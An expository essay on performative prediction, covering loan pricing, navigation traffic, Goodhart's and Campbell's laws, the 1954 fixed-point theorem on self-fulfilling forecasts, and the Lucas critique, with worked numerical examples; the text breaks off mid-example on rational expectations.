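# Performative feedback: when measuring or predicting a population changes it

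## How a measurement or a prediction changes what it describes

A prediction or measurement is performative when publishing it or acting on it changes the people, outcomes or data it describes. Credit scores and school exam averages, for example, can be performative. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something, as when saying "I apologize" makes an apology. A forecast about people often affects them, unlike a forecast of rain, because they or someone with power over them can act on it.

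Lending and traffic are recurring examples in the literature, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) used both when it brought the idea into machine learning. In lending, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The higher payments strain the applicant's budget, making default more likely than it was when the bank made its estimate.

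Field trials give this mechanism mixed support. Karlan and Zinman, in *Observing Unobservables*, worked with a South African lender that mailed 58,000 loan offers at randomly chosen rates and revealed a second random rate only after a borrower had agreed to the first. This design separates the effect of the terms on a given borrower from their effect on who borrows, and it yielded evidence of moral hazard, meaning that repayment depends partly on the terms. Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of field evidence, *Interest Rates and Consumer Credit in South Africa*, reports that higher rates reduced repayment, but they also deterred many applicants, so part of the drop may reflect who still borrowed. Evidence from credit cards suggests that the effect is not large. In Mexico, Castellanos and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulties of Financial Inclusion via Large Banks*, studied 162,000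 cardholders whom a bank had randomly assigned to annual rates between 15% and 45%, and to different minimum payments, for 26 months. *Bancarizing with credit cards* (2020), on a randomized trial that varied the same two terms, reports that even large changes hardly affected default. The bank example therefore illustrates the mechanism fairly, but the size of the effect depends on the borrowers and the contract, and may sometimes be close to zero.

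In the traffic case, a navigation service predicts which road is fastest and shows it to its users. If enough of them take it, the road fills and stops being the fastest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a crowd is leaving a concert, an accident partly blocks the main road, and everyone's phone shows a small country road as quicker at the same time.

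In simulations, navigation services concentrate traffic on fewer roads, but their effect on emissions varies. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) models traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of vehicles that follow a real service's routes from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In heavy traffic, vehicles used 4 to 14% fewer road segments at full adoption than at no adoption, depending on the city and the service. In Rome, routes from Bing Maps raised average carbon dioxide emissions 9% above the level with no users once adoption passed a certain share, but in Milan, routes from Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19 to 22% at full adoption. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) derives a worse possibility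 from a mathematical model of drivers travelling between two points, in which traffic can settle into a state where only some of it gets through and the rest queues at the start.

### The loop

Both cases follow the same sequence.

1. An institution measures or predicts something. The bank estimates a chance of default; the service estimates travel times.
2. It publishes the result or acts on it. The bank sets an interest rate; the service displays a route.
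3. The population responds. Borrowers struggle with the payments; drivers change roads.
4. The response produces new data, in the form of repayment records or speeds on each road.
5. The institution updates its model or metric with the new data and goes back to the first step.

The first three steps are enough for a performative effect, but the effect becomes a loop only when the changed data reach the model again. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) state this condition for their lending example in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. The simulations of the three Italian cities did not include this step. Cornacchia's team requested routes from the services based on typical traffic, so the recommendations never adjusted to the jams they had caused. A live service would detect a jam and redirect people, which might relieve it or move it to the next road.

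The fifth step uses some terms from machine learning. A predictive model is a formula that takes in facts about a case, called features, and outputs a predicted outcome. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. A loss is a score for how wrong one prediction was, and training means choosing the parameters that minimize the average loss over a set of past cases. Retraining repeats this on newer cases. The distribution is how common each combination of features and outcome is in the population the cases come from. The textbook theory of training assumes that the distribution stays the same whatever model the institution uses, and performative prediction drops that one assumption.

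Suppose that 20 of every 100 applicants with a certain kind of file have defaulted in the past. Count default as 1 and repayment as 0, and let the loss be the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. The best prediction for the group is 0.20, and its average loss is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The bank acts on this prediction by raising the group's interest rate, after which 26 in 100 default. The model hasn't changed, but its average loss is now 0.26 × 0.8² + 0.74 × 0.2² = 0.196. Retraining on the new loans moves the prediction to 0.26 but reduces the loss only to 0.192, because most of the increase came from outcomes becoming harder to predict. The bank may then respond to the new prediction by raising the rate again.

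Perdomo and colleagues say practitioners usually see this process as a cat-and-mouse game, in which they retrain their models again and again as the population changes. Whether this cycle ends depends on how strongly the population reacts, and their stability theorem gives a condition under which it ends.

### Four things that can move

Data can change in several ways, which call for different remedies. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and sorted the loops into five types, according to which part of the process the decision feeds back into. Four categories are enough to follow the loop across fields: features, outcomes, records and the standard of judgement.

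Gaming means changing the measured features without changing the outcome they should indicate. For example, a loan applicant who learns that lenders like to see several open credit lines can open some, which improves the application but not the applicant's ability to repay. Features also change without any gaming, as when a credit score rises because a borrower repays a loan or falls because the borrower defaults. Some deliberate changes also improve the outcome. A student who studies for an admission test may end up better prepared, while one who only practises the test format may not. In the data, real improvement can preserve the relation between features and outcome while increasing the number of people with good features, whereas gaming breaks that relation.

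Outcomes are what happens to people after the prediction, such as the default brought on by a higher interest rate, or the crowded road. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines this kind of effect narrowly as outcome performativity, in which the outcome depends causally on both the features of the case and the prediction it received. Two applicants with identical files can then have different outcomes because one of them got a worse score.

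Records are the cases that enter the data. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to, and police record more crime where they patrol. A model trained on such records can go wrong even if nobody in the population changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately extreme example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to one group and one in ten to another, and the model can either treat the groups alike or favour the small one. A model trained on all applicants would treat the groups alike. But a lender whose current model favours the small group accepts only that group, sees only its repayments, and on retraining favours it as heavily as the formula permits. Records can also become fewer because people leave. Speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers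 may drive them away, leaving even fewer of their voices to train the next version.

A prediction may change the standard that makes an outcome good or bad, such as a person's tastes or opinions. A news service shows a reader the articles it predicts will interest them, and reading those articles may change what interests them. The reader would then judge the same article differently. Pagan and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 simulated users, each with some level of interest in one item. The system recommends the item to users with high predicted interest, and each round moves a user's interest toward what the system showed. The users gradually split into two groups. This shift in interest is an assumption of the simulation, so the result shows what would follow if recommendations changed tastes but is not evidence that they do.

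One decision can change several of these at once. Refusing a loan may discourage similar people from applying, which changes the records. It may also prompt others to tidy up their credit files, which changes the features.

### Accuracy, proxies and Goodhart's law

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it or acting on it makes it more accurate, and self-defeating (also called "self-negating") if doing so makes it less accurate. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives an example of each from digital platforms. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. A traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and make it busier.

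Perdomo and colleagues call the bank example a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is right for the flat prediction "this applicant will default" but not always for a probability. In the invented numbers above, the forecast of 20% raised defaults to 26%, so the outcome moved in the direction of the warning, yet the forecast became less accurate. Kehrenberg and colleagues also observe that a model that triggers higher rates ends up underestimating the risk.

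Whether a measurement or prediction is accurate is also a separate question from whether anyone gets what they want. The proxy is the quantity that someone measures and optimizes, and the goal is the quantity that they want. When exam scores stand in for learning, the scores are the proxy and learning is the goal. Goodhart's law says that pressure on a proxy tends to make it a worse guide to the goal. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when officials use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. It now usually circulates as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart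 effect more precisely, as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal caused by optimization, and describes four types, which are regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which optimizing the proxy too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

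Goodhart's law and performativity overlap, but they are not the same. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues that is clearly both, a model predicts school success partly from the number of books at home, and a family that hears of this buys books. The crowded road is harder to describe as a case of Goodhart's law. The prediction fails there even though no driver is trying to fool the service, and travel time is both what the service predicts and what the driver cares about.

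### Change from outside and change on purpose

Data also shift for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, offer the example of a hospital whose patients grow older year by year, whatever software it runs. The general name for such movement, from any source, is concept drift, and performative change is the part of it that the model causes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue that real settings nearly always contain both, and write the data at time t as a mixture:

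D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

Here θ is the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying the model, and P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect. The weight α_t ranges from 0, where all of the change is performative, to 1, where all of it comes from causes other than the model.

In practice α_t is hard to know. Standard drift detectors raise an alarm when data change but cannot show whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) proposes a detector meant to do this. The obvious alternative is an experiment that runs two models at the same time on similar groups, so that ageing or a recession affects both alike, and compares the results. The comparison can still understate the effect when the groups share an environment. In the Italian simulations, vehicles that ignored the navigation service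 still sat in the traffic that its users created, so Cornacchia and colleagues treat their estimates as conservative.

A performative effect can be the purpose of a prediction. Some school districts in the United States predict each high-school student's chance of graduating and spend extra resources on those whose chance looks low. When the help works, the forecast of failure turns out wrong, as the district intended. But this makes the model harder to maintain. Flagged students who graduated because of the help enter the new data as graduates, and a model retrained without a record of the help may stop flagging students like them. *Actions Have Consequences* cites earlier work in which this kind of careless updating degraded a model's performance.

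There is disagreement about how to handle effects that people may want. Fybish and Susnjak report two positions from Khosrowi's work. On the appraisal view, performativity can be good, and a model should be judged partly by its effects. On the mitigation view, modellers should predict how people will respond to a forecast and correct the forecast for that response. Khosrowi criticizes the appraisal view because values may then shape a model in ways that make it less credible, and the mitigation view because it may remove effects worth having. In the school district example, a student who graduates despite the forecast counts as a success on the appraisal view, while on the mitigation view the forecast should already account for the help.

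## Whether a published forecast can still come true (1928 to 1954)

In his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* (*Economic Forecasting*), the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts cannot succeed, because people react to them. At the time, many economists hoped that new statistical methods would let them chart the course of the economy. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's summary of the argument, any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome.

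*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) repeats a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a wheat surplus and a sharp fall in price. Growers believe the forecast and use so much of their land for other things that the surplus never occurs.

The economist could try to allow for this by announcing a smaller fall. But growers would react to the smaller figure too, and Morgenstern thought the corrections would never end. He compared the problem to Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes by train. Moriarty has to guess whether Holmes will ride to Dover or get off early at Canterbury, and if Holmes learns of the guess, he will choose the other station.

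Morgenstern also doubted that economic data could support forecasts at all. *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics to Make Economic Forecasts* (2020) recounts his complaint that samples were too small and too mixed for statistical inference. This objection applies even to unpublished forecasts.

Twenty years later the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described the opposite case in his essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His main example is a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, and they hurry to withdraw their money. The bank has lent most of that money out and cannot call it back in a day, so it fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false description of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a forecast that the bank would survive would also have come true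 if the depositors had believed it.

### The theorem of 1954

Two 1954 papers showed that Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow from the fact that people react. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events because the people concerned never hear them, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction will come true even though it changes what happens.

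Let f be the published forecast and R(f) the outcome it causes, both as shares between 0 and 1. The response function R is continuous if its graph has no jumps, so that a slightly different forecast leads to a slightly different outcome.

**Theorem.** If R is continuous and its values lie between 0 and 1, then at least one forecast f* satisfies R(f*) = f*.

**Proof.** Let g(f) = R(f) − f, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. At f = 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, so g(0) ≥ 0. At f = 1 it cannot be higher, so g(1) ≤ 0. Since R is continuous, g is too. By the intermediate value theorem, g(f) = 0 for some f in [0, 1], and at that f the outcome equals the forecast.

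A forecast with this property is a fixed point of R. When a forecast covers several quantities, such as the prices of many goods or the vote shares of many parties, the intermediate value theorem is no longer enough. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to any number of quantities.

In the market that Grunberg and Modigliani modelled, the price depends on what suppliers expect, and their expectations depend on the forecast. If an economist announces a very low price for wheat, few farmers plant it and the actual price turns out higher than announced. A very high forecast leads farmers to plant more, which pushes the actual price below it. At some price between the two, the forecast matches the actual price. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events lie in making a correct private prediction, one that is not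 published.

### A worked election

Suppose that a candidate will win 52% of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. Voters ignore a forecast of 50%, but every point above or below 50 moves the result 0.4 points in the same direction. This is a bandwagon effect, and the response function is:

R(f) = 0.52 + 0.4(f − 0.5)

If a pollster publishes the private forecast of 52%, the candidate gets 52.8%, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. A published forecast comes true when R(f) = f, which gives 0.6f = 0.32, or f = 53.3%. With an underdog effect, in which voters move toward the candidate who is behind, the slope might be −0.4 instead. Then 1.4f = 0.72, and the forecast that comes true is 51.4%.

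More generally, if the private forecast is 0.5 + m and the slope is s, the fixed point is 0.5 + m/(1 − s). When s is less than 1, the same candidate leads in both the private forecast and the public forecast that comes true, so publishing that forecast changes only the margin.

A pollster who does not know the slope might publish 52%, see how voting intentions change, and publish the new figure. The table shows this procedure over the course of a campaign.

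| Slope | Forecast that comes true | Voting intentions after each publication, starting from 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 53.3% | 52.8, 53.1, 53.2 |
| −0.4 | 51.4% | 51.2, 51.5, 51.4 |
| −1.5 | 50.8% | 49, 53.5, 46.75 |

Each publication multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope. With a slope of 0.4 or −0.4 the distance shrinks, which also matters for repeated retraining. With a slope of −1.5 it grows by half each time. Vote shares cannot pass 0 or 100%, so R must level off there, and after about ten rounds the forecasts would swing between those two extremes. The theorem still holds because R remains continuous, but it only guarantees that a fixed point exists, here 50.8%, and does not give the pollster a way to reach it.

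Bisection, a search method that follows the logic of the proof, works better in this case. A forecast of 50% leads to 52%, so it was too low, and a forecast of 52% leads to 49%, so it was too high. The pollster then tries 51%, which leads to 50.5% and is also too high, and keeps halving the interval. This finds 50.8% without a formula for R, but only if voters respond the same way every time and keep believing the pollster after several wrong published forecasts. There is no equally simple method for finding several quantities at once.

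### Responses that jump

If the response function jumps, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose a school district helps every student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 60%, and this help raises one student's chance from 55% to 65%. Any forecast below 60% then leads to a 65% chance, and any other forecast leads to a 55% chance, so neither kind comes true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that school counsellors often use cutoffs like this.

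Some critics of Simon object that choices are always discrete. The cosmologist John Barrow wrote in a 1998 letter to a newspaper that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was answering a reviewer, Steven Durlauf, who thought this objection missed the point. Barrow is clearly right about predictions of one person's choice. Holmes has two options and can take whichever one Moriarty doesn't announce. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers conjecture that people could fulfil or defy a prediction of their own behaviour even in a deterministic universe.

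The objection is weaker for a large electorate. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the outcome goes from above it to below it, so the two can fail to meet only if the outcome jumps down past the forecast. The best forecast near that point misses by at most about half the jump. In the school example, the jump is ten points and the best forecast misses by five. If a million voters change their minds at different forecasts, each moves the result by a millionth, and the error is too small for a pollster to notice. A large jump requires many people to react at the same threshold, for instance if a candidate's supporters all stay at home once the forecast passes 60%.

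*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) makes a different objection, that the main difficulty with Simon's proof is sociological, not mathematical. The proof assumes that a population has a definite response to each forecast, and no theorem can settle whether people are that regular.

### Forecasters who do not know the response

Even if a true forecast exists, finding it takes a lot of information. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation of the model, including how far suppliers will believe the announcement. In the bandwagon election, if only half of the voters who would react believe the forecast, the slope falls to 0.2 and the true forecast moves from 53.3% to 52.5%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole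 economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model gives more hope for public forecasts. In it, people choose whether to cooperate and revise their expectations after each mistake. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. When there are many hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe it. When everyone is a tracker, a public forecast can come true if people fully believe it, even if no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster's difficulty is getting people to believe it.

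Perdomo proves a stronger result that doesn't require the response function to be known or continuous. It applies to forecasters who make many predictions and may randomize them. He judges the forecasts by multicalibration. Calibration means, for example, that about 30% of the events given a 30% forecast happen, and multicalibration also requires forecasts to match outcomes within chosen groups of people.

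The method starts with an existing algorithm that forecasts one case at a time. Its errors balance out in the long run even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the forecast, so it can handle a population whose reactions defeat forecasts. After n cases the forecaster has n prediction rules, and picks one of them at random for each new case. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many cases.

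Perdomo illustrates the need for randomness with an event whose probability is one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or less and one point below any forecast over 50%. No single forecast comes true. But if the forecaster picks 50% or 50.1% with equal chance, the event happens with probability 51% or 49.1%, which averages 50.05%, the same as the average forecast. Someone who checked the two forecasts separately would still find each wrong by a point, so the match holds only for checks that treat almost equal forecasts almost alike.

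This answers Morgenstern better for a hospital or a school district that makes thousands of predictions than for an economist with one forecast for next year. It covers only outcome performativity, so it leaves out settings where forecasts given to other people also affect a person's outcome.

Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can be nearly useless. In his example, the randomized forecast is always close to 50%, and its average squared error is about 0.25, almost the largest that any forecast in the example can have. If the forecaster published 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Publishing 0% reduces the error by making the event rare, not by drawing on better knowledge of the population.

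### Several true forecasts

The theorem guarantees at least one true forecast, but there may be more. Suppose the bandwagon effect is much stronger, with a slope of 2, but each candidate has loyal supporters who make up 30% of voters. The response function is now 0.52 + 2(f − 0.5), except that the result cannot fall below 30% or rise above 70%. Three forecasts come true: 30%, 48% and 70%. The candidate would win with 52% if nobody published a forecast, but loses if the published forecast is 30% or 48%.

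A pollster who knows all this and publishes one of the three true forecasts is choosing the winner. Checking the forecast against the result would not reveal this, because the forecast would be exactly right. The pollster might deny any motive to manipulate the election and follow a neutral rule, such as publishing the true forecast closest to the private one, but here that rule selects 48% and makes the other candidate win. The only forecast that leaves the result at 52% is 50%, which is false. The pollster therefore cannot publish an accurate forecast without changing the result, and one who wants to avoid influencing the election would do better to publish nothing. AI predictors can face the same choice among true forecasts.

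Forecasters can also influence events with forecasts they know are false. Palacio-Vera observes that a forecaster who knew exactly how far trackers believed the announcement could publish a false prediction while privately making a correct one. In the election above, the pollster could announce 60% and expect 70%.

### Reflexive predictions

Philosophers of science discussed these effects from the 1960s under the name "reflexive predictions". Harel sets out the definition that Buck proposed in 1963, which has four conditions:

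1. The prediction would have had a different truth value if its publication status had been different.
2. That status was necessary for people to form the beliefs that affected their actions.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal or unexpected.

The underdog election illustrates the first condition. The forecast of 51.4% comes true only because the pollster publishes it; otherwise the candidate would get 52%. This makes it self-fulfilling, even though voters moved against the leader. The private forecast of 52% is self-defeating once published, under either the bandwagon or the underdog effect. The fourth condition is harder to defend. A pollster who worked out 51.4% in advance expected the effect, so the forecast might not count as reflexive, even though publication made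 it true.

George Romanos replied in 1973 with a simpler definition, in which a prediction is reflexive if the way someone formulates and spreads it helps make it true or false. Harel objects that this includes cases where nobody reacts to what the prediction says. For example, a scholar could predict how many articles open journals will publish next year and make the prediction true by publishing it as one of those articles. Harel instead requires that people believe the prediction and that their reaction is enough to change whether it comes true. He concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. This is compatible with the 1954 theorem because the theorem assumes a continuous response, and not every response is continuous.

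Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, prefers to define a prediction as reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the predicted event, even if the prediction would have come true anyway. This definition suits polls and risk scores better than an all-or-nothing test because most of their effects are matters of degree. Kopec also argues that philosophers in the 1970s agreed too quickly that reflexive predictions cause only minor problems.

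### How voters respond to forecasts

Researchers disagree about whether real electorates have a positive or a negative slope. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes a continuing dispute over whether early leaders usually extend their lead or lose part of it. The answer may depend on the country and on whether voters see opinion polls or early results from other districts. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, traces the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concern for fairness. The two effects could occur in the same election and partly cancel out. In a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often discussed their vote with others.

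Forecasts can also affect whether people vote. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning instead of an expected share of the vote. If a pollster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote and the typical error is two points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 84%. In 2016, such forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99% chance of becoming president, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*.

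Westwood and his co-authors report that these forecasts made people more certain of the outcome, confused many of them, and lowered turnout in experiments. Messing's online account of *Projecting confidence* describes a national survey experiment in which some participants saw a candidate's chance of winning a hypothetical race and others saw the equivalent vote share with its margin of error. Those who saw the chance of winning were much more certain that one candidate would win.

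The evidence for lower turnout is less direct. According to Pew Research Center, it comes from a behavioural economic game in which very high or very low forecasts made participants less likely to vote. A game can show that people respond to a forecast when little else is at stake, but habit, duty and campaigning also bring people to the polls in a real election. The effect on the result would also depend on who stays at home. If both sides lose the same proportion of their voters, the vote shares do not change, but if the favourite's supporters are more complacent, the effect works like an underdog response. In their *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*, addressed to an election-forecasting site, the three researchers said their work could not establish whether forecasts had decided the 2016 election.

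## Policy rules, rankings and pricing formulas that changed behaviour (1975 to 2007)

A government policy based on a relationship in past data can fail if people change their behaviour in response to the policy. In the 1970s, Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem at the Bank of England, Donald Campbell described one in the evaluation of social programmes, and Robert Lucas described one in the models economists used to compare policies.

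### Goodhart and the money supply

In the early 1970s many central banks began to set targets for money supply growth to control inflation. They could count money in several ways. In Britain, M1 was a narrow measure and M3 was a broader one that included interest-bearing deposits.

A monetary target depends on a demand-for-money equation, which estimates how much money people and firms want to hold, given their incomes, prices and interest rates. If the equation is stable, the central bank can work out which interest rate will produce the amount of money it wants. In his 1997 memoir, *Whither Now?*, Goodhart recalls helping to estimate such equations for the Bank of England in 1970 and finding them quite stable. The Bank used this result as one argument for ending the ceilings on bank lending that had been in place more or less continuously since 1939. If interest rates predictably affected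 the money supply, the Bank did not need direct controls. In 1971 it abolished the ceilings, and the main banks gave up their agreements on interest rates.

Goodhart's equation for broad money broke down within about two years. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), measured the failure by fitting equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then forecasting each of the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than forecast in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error (its typical error in the earlier data). The M1 equation had only two errors that large. The worst forecasts were for companies' holdings of M3, where one quarterly error exceeded 11%.

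Hacche attributed the failure mainly to the 1971 reform. Banks had started to compete for large deposits, partly by issuing certificates of deposit, which made holding money in this form more attractive to companies. Adding the interest rate on these certificates to the equations made the growth of M3 easier to explain. Goodhart adds that competition pushed deposit rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. This would have raised M3 without anyone spending more.

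The Bank could not have learned this from its past data, because the banks' agreements had fixed the gaps between interest rates for decades and nobody had seen what would happen when those gaps changed. Some of the Bank's staff instead worked out the danger from the banks' incentives. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) describes three internal papers from the autumn of 1969, one of them by Goodhart. All three argued that without ceilings or the cartel, the Bank would still need some power to limit what banks could bid for deposits. At the end of 1973 the Bank introduced a limit on the growth of interest-bearing deposits, which a colleague of Goodhart's named the "corset", and M3 growth slowed rapidly.

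Goodhart noticed that demand-for-money equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the equation for the central bank's preferred measure of money almost always failed worst. He based the remark now known as Goodhart's law on this pattern, and made it as a joke in a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In that paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), he calls the Bank of England's experience with the new system troublesome and at times unhappy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

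Goodhart's observation has other possible explanations. The oil shock, high inflation and a property boom would have disturbed these equations under any policy. Chance may also have played a part. Countries tended to choose the measure with the most stable record, and the best of several records usually owes something to luck, so the chosen measure would look less stable later even if nobody reacted to the choice. But chance alone should leave it about as reliable as the others, and Goodhart reported that it did worse. The British case gives better evidence of a causal effect because Hacche could point to the change in the banks' behaviour. However, the banks were responding to a reform that the Bank had justified partly with the equation, not trying to defeat a target.

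### Campbell and social indicators

The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark. He claimed that the more an institution uses a quantitative social indicator, such as a crime rate or test score, to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

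Campbell's clearest example was a teaching programme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border. Private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and the contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score improved. They taught the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by saying that improving scores on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators of learning under normal teaching, but lost their value once scores became the aim of the teaching.

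His police example shows how an indicator can damage the activity it measures. Some cities judged their police by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve this figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that burglars often confessed to crimes they had not committed. Soviet factories also distorted their production to meet targets. A nail factory would make the largest nails if its target was total weight and the smallest if its target was the number of nails.

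Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and it can't show how often indicators become corrupt. In one comparison, he noted that officials in Chicago guarded the vote count much more carefully than the census, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right to, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. This fits his claim, but elections and censuses differ in many other ways.

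Campbell suggested looking for arrangements that protect an indicator. An outside evaluator discovered the cheating in Texarkana, and in a later project in Seattle a teachers' union acted as the watchdog. Many people also hoped that using several imperfect indicators together would help, although he noted doubts about this.

Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's claim closest to their adversarial category, in which people with different goals undermine the measure. They also warn that their four categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed.

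### Lucas and the inflation example

Campbell's police officers and contractors knew which number mattered and set out to improve it. The American economist Robert Lucas showed that a statistical relationship can also fail when people are simply making sensible plans. His target was the standard method for comparing economic policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), writes the economy that this method assumes as:

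y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, e_t)

Here y_t describes the state of the economy in period t, x_t contains policies and other outside influences, e_t is a random shock, and θ is a set of parameters that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, an economist changes x_t, keeps θ the same, and simulates the results. Lucas objected that θ summarizes the decisions of consumers and firms, and those decisions depend on their expectations. If a new policy changes their expectations, it changes θ as well.

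A simple relation between inflation and production illustrates the problem. The output gap is the percentage by which production is above or below its normal level. Suppose that production rises only when inflation is higher than people expected:

output gap = 2 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years, inflation has varied a little around 2%, and people have expected 2%. Years with 3% inflation had an output gap of 2 points, and years with 1% had a gap of −2. An economist who fits a line to these data finds a slope of 2 and concludes that 5% inflation would raise output by 2 × (5 − 2) = 6 points. If the government surprises everyone with 5% inflation, output does rise by 6 points. But once people expect 5%, the gap returns to 2 × (5 − 5) = 0 while inflation stays at 5%, and another 6-point rise would require 8% inflation.

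The slope in the new data is still 2, but the line has moved. An economist who refitted it regularly could make good forecasts for the next few months and still be badly wrong about the effects of a permanent policy change. Lucas argued that this was roughly the situation of forecasters in his day. They rarely used data from before 1947, often revised their equations, and shifted a forecast up or down when recent errors were all in the same direction. He thought these practices showed that the parameters were drifting, and he did not criticize the forecasters for them.

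He represented the drift with a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which the parameters θ take a small random step each period. Independent steps add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so after 100 periods the parameters are typically ten times as far from where they started as after one. This distance keeps growing without limit, so a model can be accurate in the short term without giving any useful information about the long term.

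Lucas also applied the argument to consumer spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a share k of their permanent income, roughly the income they can expect over the long run, and largely save any temporary gain. An economist who compares spending with actual income will find a slope of:

k × V_p / (V_p + V_t)

V_p and V_t are the variances of permanent and temporary income. With k = 0.9, V_p = 3 and V_t = 1, the slope is 0.675. Suppose the government then starts paying tax rebates at irregular times. A forecaster using the old slope would predict that people will spend 67.5% of each rebate, but according to the theory they will spend almost none. If the rebates raise V_t to 3, the slope in new data will fall to 0.45, even though nobody's habits or preferences have changed.

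### Rational expectations as a fixed point

To predict the effect of a policy, an economist therefore needs a theory of what people will expect. Lucas used an idea from John Muth, who gave the name "rational expectations" to the assumption that the probabilities people act on are the true ones. Under this assumption, people make no systematic mistakes, though they still can't foresee random shocks.

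Rational expectations are a fixed point, because people's beliefs affect the outcome and the outcome has to match the beliefs. Suppose that a central bank allows inflation of 1% plus half of whatever the public expects. If people expect e, inflation will be:

R(e) = 1 + 0.5e

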